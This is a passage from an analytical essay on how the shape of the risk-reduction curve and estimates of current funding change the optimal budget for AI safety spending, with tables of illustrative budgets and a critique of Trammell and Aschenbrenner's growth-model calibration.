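| 0 (power law) | 1.12% | 1.38% | 1.71% |
| 0.25 | 2.21% | 2.45% | 1.98% |
| 0.5 | 1.91% | 3.93% | 2.55% |
| 0.75 | 0.99% | 3.96% | 3.98% |
| 1 (exponential) | 0.53% | 2.99% | 6.88% |

When today's spending is small, the optimal budget can lie outside the range between the two standard curves' answers, so those answers are not reliable limits. With spending at 0.01% of consumption, the standard curves give budgets of 1.12% and 0.53%, but the optimum rises to a little over 2.3% when ζ is around one third.

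The intermediate budgets are larger because the optimum depends on the product of the remaining risk and the elasticity. This product is small on the power law because the elasticity stays low, even though much of the risk remains, and small on the exponential because almost none of the risk remains once the elasticity is high. With ζ at 0.25, the remaining risk at the optimum is 0.32% and the elasticity is 0.39, which gives a larger product than on either standard curve.

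Two risk curves can also give similar budgets but very different levels of remaining risk. With today's spending at 0.01%, a ζ of −0.25 gives a budget of 0.52% of consumption, almost the same as under the exponential curve. The remaining risk, however, is 0.78%, about 140 times as high as under the exponential. Two governments could therefore have sound reasons to spend the same sum on safety, even though one expects to nearly eliminate the risk and the other expects most of it to remain.

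In most models, the choice of formula determines ζ. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their computing power between improving a system's performance and making it safe. The odds that a developer avoids a disaster are proportional to the computing power it uses for safety, raised to a constant exponent. When the risk is small and the system's performance is fixed, the risk curve is very nearly a power law whose elasticity is that exponent. For example, the exponent of 0.5 in one of the paper's illustrations gives an elasticity of 0.495 when the risk is 1%.

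Jensen and colleagues chose the formula because experiments have shown that neural network performance tends to follow a power law in computing power. They cite two papers in which some measures of safety do too, but acknowledge that there is far less research on safety. A safety benchmark score also doesn't directly measure the probability of a catastrophe. With many independent safeguards, for example, the overall risk could fall much faster than any single score suggested.

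Researchers would need the elasticity at two or more levels of spending to estimate ζ. Even an accurate judgement of today's elasticity alone gives no information about ζ.

### What the world spends on AI safety

The remaining input is today's spending. Estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because they include different things.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* gives the lowest recent figure for global spending, just over $100 million in 2024. The post compares this with Jones's results and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much.

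Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of philanthropic funders last updated in November 2026, gives a more detailed count. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $570 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided $409 million of that, so the total depends heavily on how one funder classifies its grants. Coefficient itself reports $351 million in 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field.

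Manifund's expected amounts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total, but this sum is rougher. It includes $1 billion from Coefficient for catastrophic risks in general and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, a figure from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its grants in this area by the start of November. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, but Manifund notes that Coefficient's public database omits some large grants, including one of $160 million.

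PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses a narrower definition and puts philanthropic funding for "strict" AI safety at $220 million in 2025, well under half of Manifund's total for the same year.

These philanthropic totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may be the largest part of total safety spending. Jones's guess of perhaps a billion dollars a year across all the companies is one of the few public figures. Outsiders have tried less direct measures. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* makes a rough estimate from staffing and likens investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. The LessWrong post *how much of ai labs research is safety* measures safety's share of the companies' research, but describes the connection between the measurement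 and the thing of interest as dubious.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as safety spending. Work that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably may reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it also improves the product, so a company could reasonably report all or none of its cost as safety spending.

The size of the AI industry gives some idea of the possible range of safety spending. According to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), US hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, will alone invest about $800 billion this year. If safety spending equalled 1% of $1 trillion, it would be $10 billion, or about 0.05% of American consumption. To reach 1% of American consumption, as in the bottom row of the first table, it would have to equal almost a fifth of that $1 trillion, and nobody suggests it is anywhere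 near that much.

### What the estimates do to the budgets

The next table uses each estimate in turn as today's spending and holds the risk at 1%, the elasticity at 0.1 and v at 18. The shares are of American consumption, although some of the money comes from other countries and the benefits would reach everyone.

| Estimate of today's spending | Amount | Share of US consumption | Power-law budget | Exponential budget |
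|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global total for 2024, from *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* | $0.1 billion | 0.0005% | 0.86% | 0.04% |
| "Strict" philanthropy in 2025, from PierreChuzeville | $0.22 billion | 0.001% | 0.92% | 0.09% |
| Philanthropy in 2025, from Manifund | $0.57 billion | 0.003% | 1.01% | 0.19% |
| The same, plus $1 billion from AI companies | $1.57 billion | 0.008% | 1.10% | 0.45% |
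| Expected philanthropy in 2026, plus $1 billion from AI companies | $2.85 billion | 0.015% | 1.16% | 0.73% |
| Expected philanthropy in 2026, plus $10 billion from AI companies | $11.85 billion | 0.062% | 1.33% | 2.16% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the figure for today's spending rises by a factor of almost 120. The power-law budget rises by about half, while the exponential budget becomes fifty times as large, going from $8 billion a year to more than $400 billion.

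Writing out the power-law budget in full shows why it is so stable:

s* = s₀^(η/(1+η)) · (v · r₀ · η)^(1/(1+η)).

On the power-law curve with η at 0.1, the budget is proportional to today's spending raised to the power 1/11, so a tenfold increase in today's spending raises the budget by 23%. On the exponential curve, risk falls by a fixed proportion with each extra s₀/η of spending, so doubling the estimate of today's spending doubles the cost of each such reduction. The planner then makes slightly fewer reductions, because M has halved, but most of the increase in cost remains.

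The better estimates of spending in 2025 and 2026 are below $5.6 billion, the level at which the ranking reverses. With an elasticity of 0.1, the power law therefore probably gives the larger budget at present. But the companies' spending is unknown. If they spend $4 billion or more on work that actually reduces the risk of catastrophe, the 2026 total passes the threshold and the exponential curve gives the larger budget.

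All these budgets assume that society can put the money to use. In PierreChuzeville's scenario model, funding for strict AI safety jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of it that year. *Safety Spending at Scale* argues that the supply of trained researchers is the main constraint until spending reaches about $10 billion a year. Even the smaller optimal budget, 0.53% of consumption, is ten times that amount. Trying to spend $100 billion on safety next year would probably reduce risk much less than building up to that level over the decade, and neither curve accounts for the difference.

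The table also depends on stating the experts' judgement in terms of a percentage change in spending. If today's spending is $100 million, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.999% costs $1 million a year. If it is $11.85 billion, the same reduction costs about $119 million. The rows therefore differ in the assumed effect of each extra dollar as well as in current spending.

Suppose instead that experts judge the effect of a fixed sum, and agree that another $19 million a year would lower the risk from 1% to 0.999%. M is then 180 whatever today's spending turns out to be, and a new estimate of spending changes the elasticity. The elasticity is 0.01 if today's spending is 0.001% of consumption, and 1 if it is 0.1%.

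The power-law budget is now the one that is sensitive to the estimate of today's spending. As that estimate goes from 0.001% to 0.01% and then 0.1% of consumption, the power-law budget goes from 0.17% to 1.12% and then 1.34%. The exponential budget stays between 0.52% and 0.62%, because the cost of each step down in risk no longer depends on how much society already spends. Before asking experts about the effect of more safety spending, an economist would do well to decide whether to ask about another one percent or another million dollars, since that choice determines which curve's budget is more affected by uncertainty about today's spending.

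## Logistic curves and floors: when one elasticity is not enough

Today's risk and elasticity determine an exponential curve or a power law, but not the ceiling of a logistic curve or the height of any floor, so many curves can fit the same elasticity. In one example below, the optimal safety budget is zero for some of these curves and a tenth of consumption for others. The budgets are again illustrative calculations, not published results.

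### Matching a logistic curve

The logistic curve has the formula r(s) = R/(1 + e^(a(s − m))), where R is the ceiling, the level from which the risk falls. Its slope is

−r′(s) = a · r(s) · (1 − r(s)/R).

The last factor is the fraction of the ceiling that spending has already removed. At small budgets this fraction can be close to zero, so another dollar achieves little. The curve is steepest halfway down. Multiplying the slope by s/r(s) gives the elasticity:

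η(s) = a · s · (1 − r(s)/R).

For the elasticity to equal η at today's spending, a must be η/(s₀ · (1 − r₀/R)). If today's risk r₀ is close to the ceiling R, then 1 − r₀/R is small and a is large, so risk will drop steeply at some point as spending increases.

An economist can also draw the S against the logarithm of spending, so that equal distances along the axis are doublings. The formula is then r(s) = R/(1 + (s/m)^b), and the elasticity is

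η(s) = b · (1 − r(s)/R).

Matching the logistic in log spending to today's elasticity gives b = η/(1 − r₀/R). As R grows, this curve approaches the power law, while the logistic in spending approaches the exponential. When b is 1 or less, each dollar removes less risk than the one before, so the curve is S-shaped only when spending is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

The next table varies only the ceiling. It holds risk at 1%, the elasticity at 0.1, v at 18 and spending at 0.01% of consumption. With these values, the exponential budget is 0.53% and the power-law budget is 1.12%.

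| Today's risk as a share of the ceiling | Budget, logistic in spending | Remaining risk | Budget, logistic in log spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.066% | 0.0003% | 0.41% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 0.18% | 0.001% | 1.95% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 0.34% | 0.003% | 1.42% | 0.54% |
| 10% | 0.50% | 0.005% | 1.15% | 0.62% |
| No ceiling | 0.53% | 0.006% | 1.12% | 0.62% |

On the logistic in spending, the optimal budget is smallest when today's risk is closest to the ceiling. If the elasticity is already 0.1 when the curve has barely begun to fall, the rest of the fall must come at spending levels not far above today's. When today's risk is 95% of the ceiling, a is 20,000, compared with a k of 1,000 on the exponential curve. Risk then falls to half the ceiling by the time spending reaches two and a half times today's level, and about $12.5 billion a year removes almost all of it.

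For the logistic in log spending, the optimal budget rises from 0.41% to nearly 2% as the ceiling rises, then falls back towards the power law's 1.12%. It peaks for the same reason that budgets are large when ζ is about one third. At 80% of the ceiling, the elasticity rises to 0.39 while more than a quarter of the risk remains.

### Matching a curve with a floor

An exponential with a floor f has the formula r(s) = f + (r₀ − f) · e^(−k(s − s₀)). Only the part above the floor responds to spending, so k must be η/(s₀ · (1 − f/r₀)) to give today's elasticity. The optimal budget is then

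s*/s₀ = 1 + (1 − f/r₀) · ln(M)/η.

With a floor, the increase in spending is the increase under the plain exponential multiplied by the share of today's risk that can be removed. A higher floor leaves less risk to remove, and because the elasticity is the same, the risk above the floor must also be cheaper to remove.

If half of the risk at zero spending is irremovable, as in Jones's baseline, the floor is 0.556%. The budget then falls from 0.53% to 0.24% of consumption, and the remaining risk rises from almost nothing to 0.56%. The planner stops there because more spending would barely reduce the risk, even though the expected loss from catastrophe is still 10% of consumption a year. A floor reduces the power-law budget proportionally less. If half of today's risk is irremovable, that budget falls from 1.12% to 0.76%, and the remaining risk is 0.71%.

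If the floor is 90% of today's risk, the exponential curve gives a budget of only 0.062%. The logistic in spending at 95% of its ceiling gives almost the same budget, 0.066%, but the exponential curve with the floor leaves more than 3,000 times as much risk.

Risk can have a floor if safeguards share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the risk stays at 10%, the same as with one technique.

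Between these extremes, risk falls exponentially toward a floor. Suppose there is a 1% chance of conditions that make every technique fail, and that each technique otherwise has an independent 10% chance of failing. The risk is then 10.9% with one technique, 2.0% with two and 1.1% with three, and adding more never brings it below 1%.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for aligning AI with seven ways in which such techniques can fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the failures are common to several techniques. One is developers' unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the performance or money they give up to make a system safe. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often the failures would coincide, so it supports the existence of a floor but doesn't establish its height. It also gives a reason to doubt that the floor is permanent, since a technique with different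 weaknesses would lower it. Dung and Mai would therefore often favour such a technique over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

The height of the floor also depends on what the budget pays for. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five routes to catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, the misuse of AI that obeys its owners, a preventive war to stop a rival, a series of disruptions ending in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Research that makes AI systems do what their developers intend would help with the first but do little about misuse or war. A budget that funds only that research therefore has a higher floor than one that also pays for diplomacy and security.

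### A losing dollar and a large budget

In all the cases so far, another dollar of safety spending bought far more than a dollar's worth of safety. The choice of curve matters even more when it buys less than a dollar's worth. Suppose safety spending is already 0.1% of consumption, about $19 billion a year, and the elasticity is only 0.004. With the risk still at 1% and v at 18, the benefit-cost ratio M is 0.72, so another dollar buys 72 cents' worth of safety.

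| Curve | Optimal budget | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 1.004% |
| Power law | 0.072% | 1.001% |
| Logistic in log spending, today's risk at 95% of the ceiling | 0.070% | 1.001% |
| Logistic in spending, today's risk at 95% of the ceiling | 7.0% | 0.075% |

The planner should cut the budget under the first three curves but raise it seventyfold, to about $1.3 trillion a year, under the last. The two logistic curves have the same ceiling, and their optimal budgets differ by a factor of a hundred only because one curve is S-shaped in dollars and the other in doublings of spending.

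The large budget comes from a stretch of rising returns. On the logistic in spending, another dollar buys 72 cents' worth of safety today, a dollar's worth when spending reaches 0.57% of consumption, and $3.79 worth at 3.8%, where the curve is steepest. The value then falls back to a dollar at 7.0%. The condition for an optimum, that another dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety, therefore holds at both 0.57% and 7.0%, but 0.57% is worse than any budget near it.

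A society that raised its safety budget in small steps and checked the return each time would probably give up. The cost of safety plus the expected loss from catastrophe is 18.1% of consumption today. As spending increases, this total rises slightly at first and returns to today's level only when spending reaches 1% of consumption, or about $190 billion a year. At the optimum, the total is 8.3%. A donor with a few million dollars loses money on all four curves, so the steep part of the S-curve helps only someone who can commit enough to reach it.

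The result is also very sensitive to the ceiling. If today's risk is 99% of the ceiling, the optimal budget is 2.3% of consumption, and at 80% it is 10.5%. At 79% it is zero, because the drop is now too gradual to pay for itself. The ceilings in the last two cases are 1.25% and 1.27%. Researchers whose estimates of the risk range from 1% to 10% can't hope to tell these apart. (With Jones's utility function, which makes large sacrifices more costly, the budget would already be zero at 80%.)

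Learning what the risk would be without safety spending would not help either. Today's budget removes so little of the risk that this figure is 1.003% or 1.004% on the exponential curve and on all the versions of the logistic in spending above. The curves differ noticeably only at budgets that nobody has tried.

### What a low elasticity can mean

A low elasticity today can mean either that safety spending is futile or that it has not reached the scale at which it works. On the exponential curve in the example, spending another percentage point of consumption on safety removes about 4% of the remaining risk, so halving the risk would take an extra 17% of consumption a year. On the curve that is logistic in spending, which has the same elasticity today, the current budget is less than a thirtieth of the amount at which the curve is steepest.

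Even without a threshold, people who expect less from the next unit of effort may want more effort in total. The Effective Altruism Forum post *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* describes two people who disagree about a risk. The first thinks each additional worker would achieve ten times as much as the second does, but that about a hundred workers would finish the job. The second expects slow progress with almost no diminishing returns, and so wants perhaps 10,000 times as much investment. The post adds that, on the second view, the problem is still a worse choice for one person deciding where to work now.

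Another possible explanation is that safety money is going to the wrong work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a law article about insuring AI developers, argues that competition already pushes companies to fix frequent failures such as invented facts, because customers notice them, while preventing rare catastrophes brings no comparable advantage. If much of what counts as safety spending goes to frequent failures, it will have little effect on catastrophic risk at any scale, and redirecting it would reduce that risk more than increasing it would.

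Spending may also have little effect now because it is too early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for an AI race, but one argument for fast development they discuss is that alignment research depends on having capable systems to study and, later, to use as researchers. If this is right, the elasticity could rise in a few years with no change in the budget, and a planner who cut spending today would have to rebuild the field later.

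### Why there might be a threshold

Fixed costs are the simplest reason why early spending may not reduce risk. If a safety programme needs computing clusters, secure facilities and trained staff before it produces anything, the first part of the budget buys no reduction in risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes underinvestment in safety research partly to upfront fixed costs and partly to competitors receiving much of the benefit.

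The article does not estimate these costs, though their size is what matters. Research groups already exist, so most of the cost of founding a field has been paid. The threshold would be as high as several percent of consumption only if the work required projects on the scale of infrastructure, such as rebuilding the world's data centres to resist theft or inspecting every large one under a treaty.

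Complementary safeguards provide a better argument. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith describes three things a civilisation needs: safety progress, which makes more powerful systems safe to build; risk evaluation, which shows how far it is safe to go; and capability restraint, the ability to stop there. He compares the problem to crossing a cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it with, and the patience to wait until it has melted, and even the best lamp is little use without the other two.

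To see why this produces an S-shaped curve, suppose that survival requires all three to work and that each has a 10% chance. Together they succeed 0.1% of the time. Doubling each chance to 20% raises this to 0.8%, a second doubling raises it to 6.4%, and a third to 51.2%. The first doubling adds less than one percentage point, while the third adds almost 45. The requirement is even stricter with several developers because, as Carlsmith notes, one may be cautious enough while another is not.

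The argument for an exponential curve assumes that catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails. Here, a single failure is enough, so improving one safeguard is worth more when the others are already good. Real precautions include both kinds. Two monitoring systems that watch the same model back each other up, but neither replaces the authority to switch the model off. Carlsmith calls his picture a highly simplified toy model, and he does not estimate what any of the three factors would cost. His model makes an S-shaped curve plausible but does not show where the curve is steep.

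### Why returns might diminish steadily

A research field usually contains many problems, and people can start with the easy ones. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* argues that each doubling of resources will then bring roughly the same benefit. This assumes that the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude and that harder ones are not systematically more valuable. If there are about as many problems at each order of magnitude, solving those at the next order takes ten times the resources and yields about the same benefit.

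The pattern is fairly robust to poor planning. In one of his simulations, researchers don't know how hard any of 100 problems is and work on all of them at once. Raising the total effort from 200 units to 1,000 cuts the return on another unit to about a quarter of its earlier value, compared with a fifth under an exact logarithmic rule.

Cotton-Barratt says that the rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters much more than the rest. AI safety is a young field, so the first exception may apply. His model also assumes that solving each problem brings its own benefit, which isn't true in Carlsmith's cave analogy. How well the model fits AI safety therefore depends on how many of the field's problems are worth solving even if the others remain unsolved.

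Modellers have mostly assumed diminishing returns. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that half of the baseline growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half rises with the square root of the share of computing power used for safety. Quadrupling that share therefore speeds up learning by 50%. This curve is steepest at the first unit, so it cannot include a threshold.

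Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume diminishing returns, and offer a check on the assumption. If a small sacrifice removes a noticeable part of the risk, returns can't stay constant for long, because risk can't fall below zero. This shows that returns diminish somewhere, as they also do on an S-shaped curve. The check doesn't work when the elasticity is very low. In the example with M at 0.72, risk could keep falling at today's rate until spending had risen by a quarter of consumption.

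They add that changing the hazard function near zero spending would not affect their long-run results. That is reasonable for a civilisation that grows richer for centuries and eventually spends heavily on safety. But in a ten-year budget problem, the shape of the curve near zero can determine whether spending anything is optimal.

Uncertainty also turns thresholds into smooth curves. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an earlier post in Cotton-Barratt's series, describes a problem on which effort achieves nothing until the total reaches some level D, when the problem is completely solved. Someone who has no idea of the scale of D, and knows only that the effort so far has not been enough, should hold a Pareto distribution over it. Under that distribution, each doubling of total effort cuts the chance that the problem is still unsolved by the same fraction. If solving the problem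 removes the risk, the expected risk is exactly a power law, with η equal to the distribution's shape parameter, so there is a better reason to use the power law than convenience.

The post also suggests a simpler assumption, that D is equally likely to lie anywhere between two limits on a logarithmic scale. Suppose these limits are yearly budgets of 0.01% and 10% of consumption, and that passing the threshold removes the whole 1% risk. With v at 18, the planner should spend 2.6% of consumption, for about an 80% chance of success. If there is only an even chance that the problem is soluble, the expected benefit of each dollar halves, the budget falls to 1.3%, and the expected risk curve has a floor at half the original risk. A floor can therefore represent the planner's doubt about whether the problem is soluble, as well as an actual limit on how far spending can reduce the risk.

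According to the post, this smoothing fails in some cases. A task may require a large, predictable piece of work first, so success is impossible below a known amount of effort. People may also have other reasons to be confident that a solution is not close, whereas a Pareto distribution always leaves some chance that the next unit of effort will succeed.

That confidence explains the difference between the budgets in the example with M at 0.72. If a threshold exists, an elasticity of 0.004 means that one percent more spending has a 0.004% chance of reaching it. At that elasticity, for someone with no idea of the threshold's scale, even a hundredfold increase would have less than a 2% chance of reaching it, and the budget should shrink slightly. To justify spending 7% of consumption, an economist would need a good reason to think the threshold lies at a few percent of consumption, such as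 a costed list of precautions that work only together.

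## Trammell and Aschenbrenner: extrapolating from one cost-effectiveness estimate

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work from an estimate by Shulman and Thornley, who judge that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would lower the risk of a global catastrophe from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That sum is about 0.064% of world consumption. A planner considering a budget of 5% has to extrapolate to spending almost eighty times larger. At that level, curves that fit the estimate equally well leave anywhere from 1% to 91% of the risk.

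### The growth model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner want to know whether faster technological progress makes civilisation more or less likely to survive. In their model, the level of technology, A, is the most that society could consume. Society keeps a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for precautions or by doing without risky products. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β,

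where δ̄ sets the scale. If x stays the same, one percent more technology raises the hazard by α percent. If technology stays the same, keeping one percent less consumption lowers the hazard by about β percent.

The model requires α to be positive, so new technology is dangerous unless policy responds. It also requires β to be larger than α, which means a society can make itself safer by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. β must also exceed 1, so that safety spending has diminishing returns.

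Once a planner starts to spend on safety, the best x satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · V,

where C is consumption, V is the value of the future, and γ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. (Jones's utility function has a γ of 2.) The left side is the benefit of consuming one percent more, and the right side is the harm from the extra hazard. When γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as society grows richer, while V rises towards an upper limit, so the hazard has to fall.

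In a poor society, the benefit of consumption exceeds the harm even when x is 1, so the society gives up nothing for safety and its hazard rises with technology. The hazard therefore first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve that some economists have drawn for pollution and income.

Faster growth then lowers the total risk in two ways. Society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and it sooner becomes rich enough to want strict safety policy. In the paper's simulation, the chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress raises it by 0.7 percentage points. According to the paper, this is not an argument against regulating risky technology, because faster growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

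In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the result differently, saying that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They add an exception in a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. If the danger comes from experiments with new technology and rises more than proportionally with the pace of those experiments, faster growth increases that part of the risk. The new abstract does not mention the calibration or any particular hazard function, and the formulas and figures below come from the December 2024 version.

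### Where the estimate comes from

The 1.85% is based on three judgements by the philosopher Toby Ord about the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley treat the three as independent, so the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. They convert the remaining 17% risk per century to 1.85% per decade.

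Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least five billion people. Nothing like that has ever happened, so they rely on near misses, statistical models, trends and other people's published estimates. They call the AI estimate the most speculative of their three risk estimates. Ord reached it by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that such AI would lead to existential catastrophe. They also accept that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones, since the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics could be more than ten years away.

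The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgement about what a set of government programmes could achieve. The measures against pandemics include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most threatening virus families, safer laboratories and better ways to trace engineered pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are trusting Shulman and Thornley's assessment of how well such measures would work.

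The estimate covers three dangers at once, which matters for an AI budget. On Ord's figures, AI alone poses a risk of about 1.05% per decade and engineered pandemics about 0.30%. If the whole reduction came from pandemic measures, they would have removed a third of the pandemic risk, but further spending of the same kind could never reduce the other 84% of the total. The combined risk curve would then have a high floor, and the estimate would provide no information about the effect of spending on AI safety.

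### From $400 billion to an exponent of 86.7

The calibration takes three steps. A fall of 0.1 points from 1.85% leaves about 94.6% of the risk. World consumption is about $72.5 trillion a year, and if it grows by 2% a year and the interest rate is 5%, the next ten years of it are worth about $626 trillion today. Spending $400 billion therefore leaves society with about 99.936% of its consumption. If x^β is at most 0.946 when x is 0.99936, then

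β > ln(0.946)/ln(0.99936) ≈ 86.7.

Without the rounding, it would be 87.0. The result is a lower bound because Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they can stay agnostic about the size of the risk, because β depends only on the proportion by which spending reduces it. That is true if experts can judge the proportion. If they are surer of the absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points, β depends heavily on the size of the risk. It would be about 165 for a risk of 1% and about 32 for a risk of 5%.

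Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the appendix that the exercise "tells us nothing" about whether a constant-elasticity hazard function is reasonable in general. They infer only that returns must diminish somewhere, because at a constant rate a sacrifice of about 1.2% would bring the hazard to zero. They write that this holds even if the estimate is wrong by up to three orders of magnitude. That margin looks too wide, because if $400 billion were less than about 1/85 as effective as Shulman and Thornley think, the hazard could fall in a straight line all the way to zero consumption.

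### An exponential under another name

As noted earlier, the elasticity in this model is constant in the consumption that society keeps, not in what it spends on safety. In terms of the safety budget, s = 1 − x, the hazard is proportional to

(1 − s)^β = exp(β · ln(1 − s)) ≈ exp(−β · s),

because ln(1 − s) is close to −s when s is small. This is the exponential curve with k equal to β. At a sacrifice of 1%, the exact formula with β at 86.7 leaves 41.8% of the hazard, and the exponential leaves 42.0%. At 5% the figures are 1.2% and 1.3%.

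The elasticity with respect to spending is β · s/(1 − s), which rises from 0.055 at the estimate's 0.064% of consumption to 0.88 at 1% and 4.6 at 5%. In the earlier notation, ζ, the percentage change in the elasticity when spending rises by one percent, is 1/(1 − s), so it is 1 at zero spending, as for the exponential, and slightly higher at larger budgets.

A β of 86.7 and an elasticity of 0.055 describe the same slope at the same point. The numbers differ because one percent of the consumption society keeps is far more money than one percent of its safety spending. An economist who mistook 86.7 for an elasticity of risk in the usual sense would think safety spending more than a thousand times as effective as the estimate implies.

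### Extrapolating to 5% of consumption

The next table compares curves at a sacrifice of 5%. Its figures are illustrative calculations that do not appear in the paper. Three of the curves fit the estimate, but the last, which uses the β of 2 from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, does not.

The budgets are those of the simple planner, with survival worth 18 years of consumption for each year of payment. The risk without spending is 1%, roughly Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the decade. It is lower than 1.85% because some people would survive the catastrophe and others will have died of something else first.

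| Curve | Hazard left after a 5% sacrifice | Optimal budget | Risk at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity in consumption kept, β = 86.7 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 0.06% |
| Elasticity rising with spending, ζ = 0.6 | 47% | 3.6% | 0.54% |
| Power law in spending | 74% | 0.8% | 0.82% |
| Constant elasticity in consumption kept, β = 2 | 90% | 0 | 1% |

The power law needs an extra assumption because its formula is undefined at zero spending. The version in the table is set so that 94.6% of the hazard remains after society spends the $400 billion, and its elasticity at that point is 0.055, the same as the first curve's. At 5% spending, it removes about a quarter of the hazard, while the first curve removes nearly all of it.

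An economist could instead start the power law at today's spending and set it so that the extra $400 billion reduces the hazard by 5.4%. The answer then depends on how much society already spends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. With that starting point, a 5% sacrifice leaves 91% of the hazard. They think the estimate is probably far too low, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of efforts also meant to prevent smaller disasters. If the true figure were 0.1% of consumption, the same sacrifice would leave 64% of the hazard.

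The curve with ζ at 0.6 gives the largest budget in the table because, as with the intermediate curves earlier, its elasticity rises as spending grows, but plenty of risk is left to remove. Its budget is close to the first curve's, but it leaves almost nine times as much risk.

### The same growth model with two exponents

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set β at 2 and α at 1 in the simulation instead of using their own calibration, partly so that the hazard starts to fall in about year 100 and changes fast enough to see on a graph. Year 0 is 1949 and year 75 is the present. The paper takes the present hazard, about 0.1% a year, from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The other main values are standard in macroeconomics: growth of 2% a year, a discount rate of 2% and a γ of 1.5.

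In this simulation, the best safety budget is zero today and remains zero for roughly another 25 years, because the first dollar buys too little safety to be worth spending. A third of the budgets in Jones's simulations are zero for the same reason.

If we change only β, to 86.7, an approximate calculation implies that society should have been spending on safety from year 0 and should now be giving up about 3.5% of its consumption. The hazard today would be about 0.005% a year, and the chance of long-run survival would be above 99%, compared with 65% in the paper.

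The 65% depends on an exponent that makes the graph easy to read. The 99% depends on the assumption that the effect of the first $400 billion continues at the same exponential rate up to a budget more than fifty times larger. Neither number is a forecast, and the paper's argument about growth does not depend on either, but anyone who quotes the survival figure is also relying on the value of β.

### Redundant safeguards

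An appendix to the paper derives a second hazard function from the assumption behind the usual argument for an exponential curve, that safeguards fail independently. Each unit of consumption carries some risk of causing a catastrophe, and society can attach safeguards to it. If society keeps a share x of its potential consumption and turns the rest into safeguards, each unit of consumption gets (1 − x)/x of them. In continuous time the hazard is then

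δ = A · x · exp(−b · (1 − x)/x),

where a larger b means more reliable safeguards.

For small sacrifices, this formula gives nearly the same results as the first. A b of about 85.7 fits Shulman and Thornley's estimate, and a sacrifice of 5% then leaves 1.0% of the hazard, compared with 1.2% on the first curve. Reasoning about safeguards may be a better basis for choosing a curve than convenience, but here it barely changes the simple planner's budget, which is 3.1% instead of 3.2%.

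One reason to question the extrapolation is that, with b at 85.7, a society that spent as much on safeguards as on consumption would cut its hazard to less than one part in 10^37 of the original level. No real set of precautions is that reliable, because at some point a weakness they share becomes a more likely cause of failure than all of them failing independently.

The two formulas differ when society gives up most of its consumption. With the exponent from the simulation, setting β to 2 and b to 1 gives both the same slope at zero spending. If society gives up 5% of its consumption, about 90% of the hazard remains under both formulas. If it gives up 90%, 1% of the hazard remains under the first and about 0.001% under the second.

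Sacrifices that large matter in the model because society grows richer without limit. With growth at 2%, α at 1 and γ at 1.5, the model behaves as follows in the long run.

| Hazard function | Share of consumption kept | Yearly fall in the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity, β = 2 | Falls by 1.2% a year | 0.4% |
| Constant elasticity, β = 86.7 | Falls by 0.034% a year | 0.98% |
| Redundant safeguards | Falls in proportion to 1/t | 1.0% |

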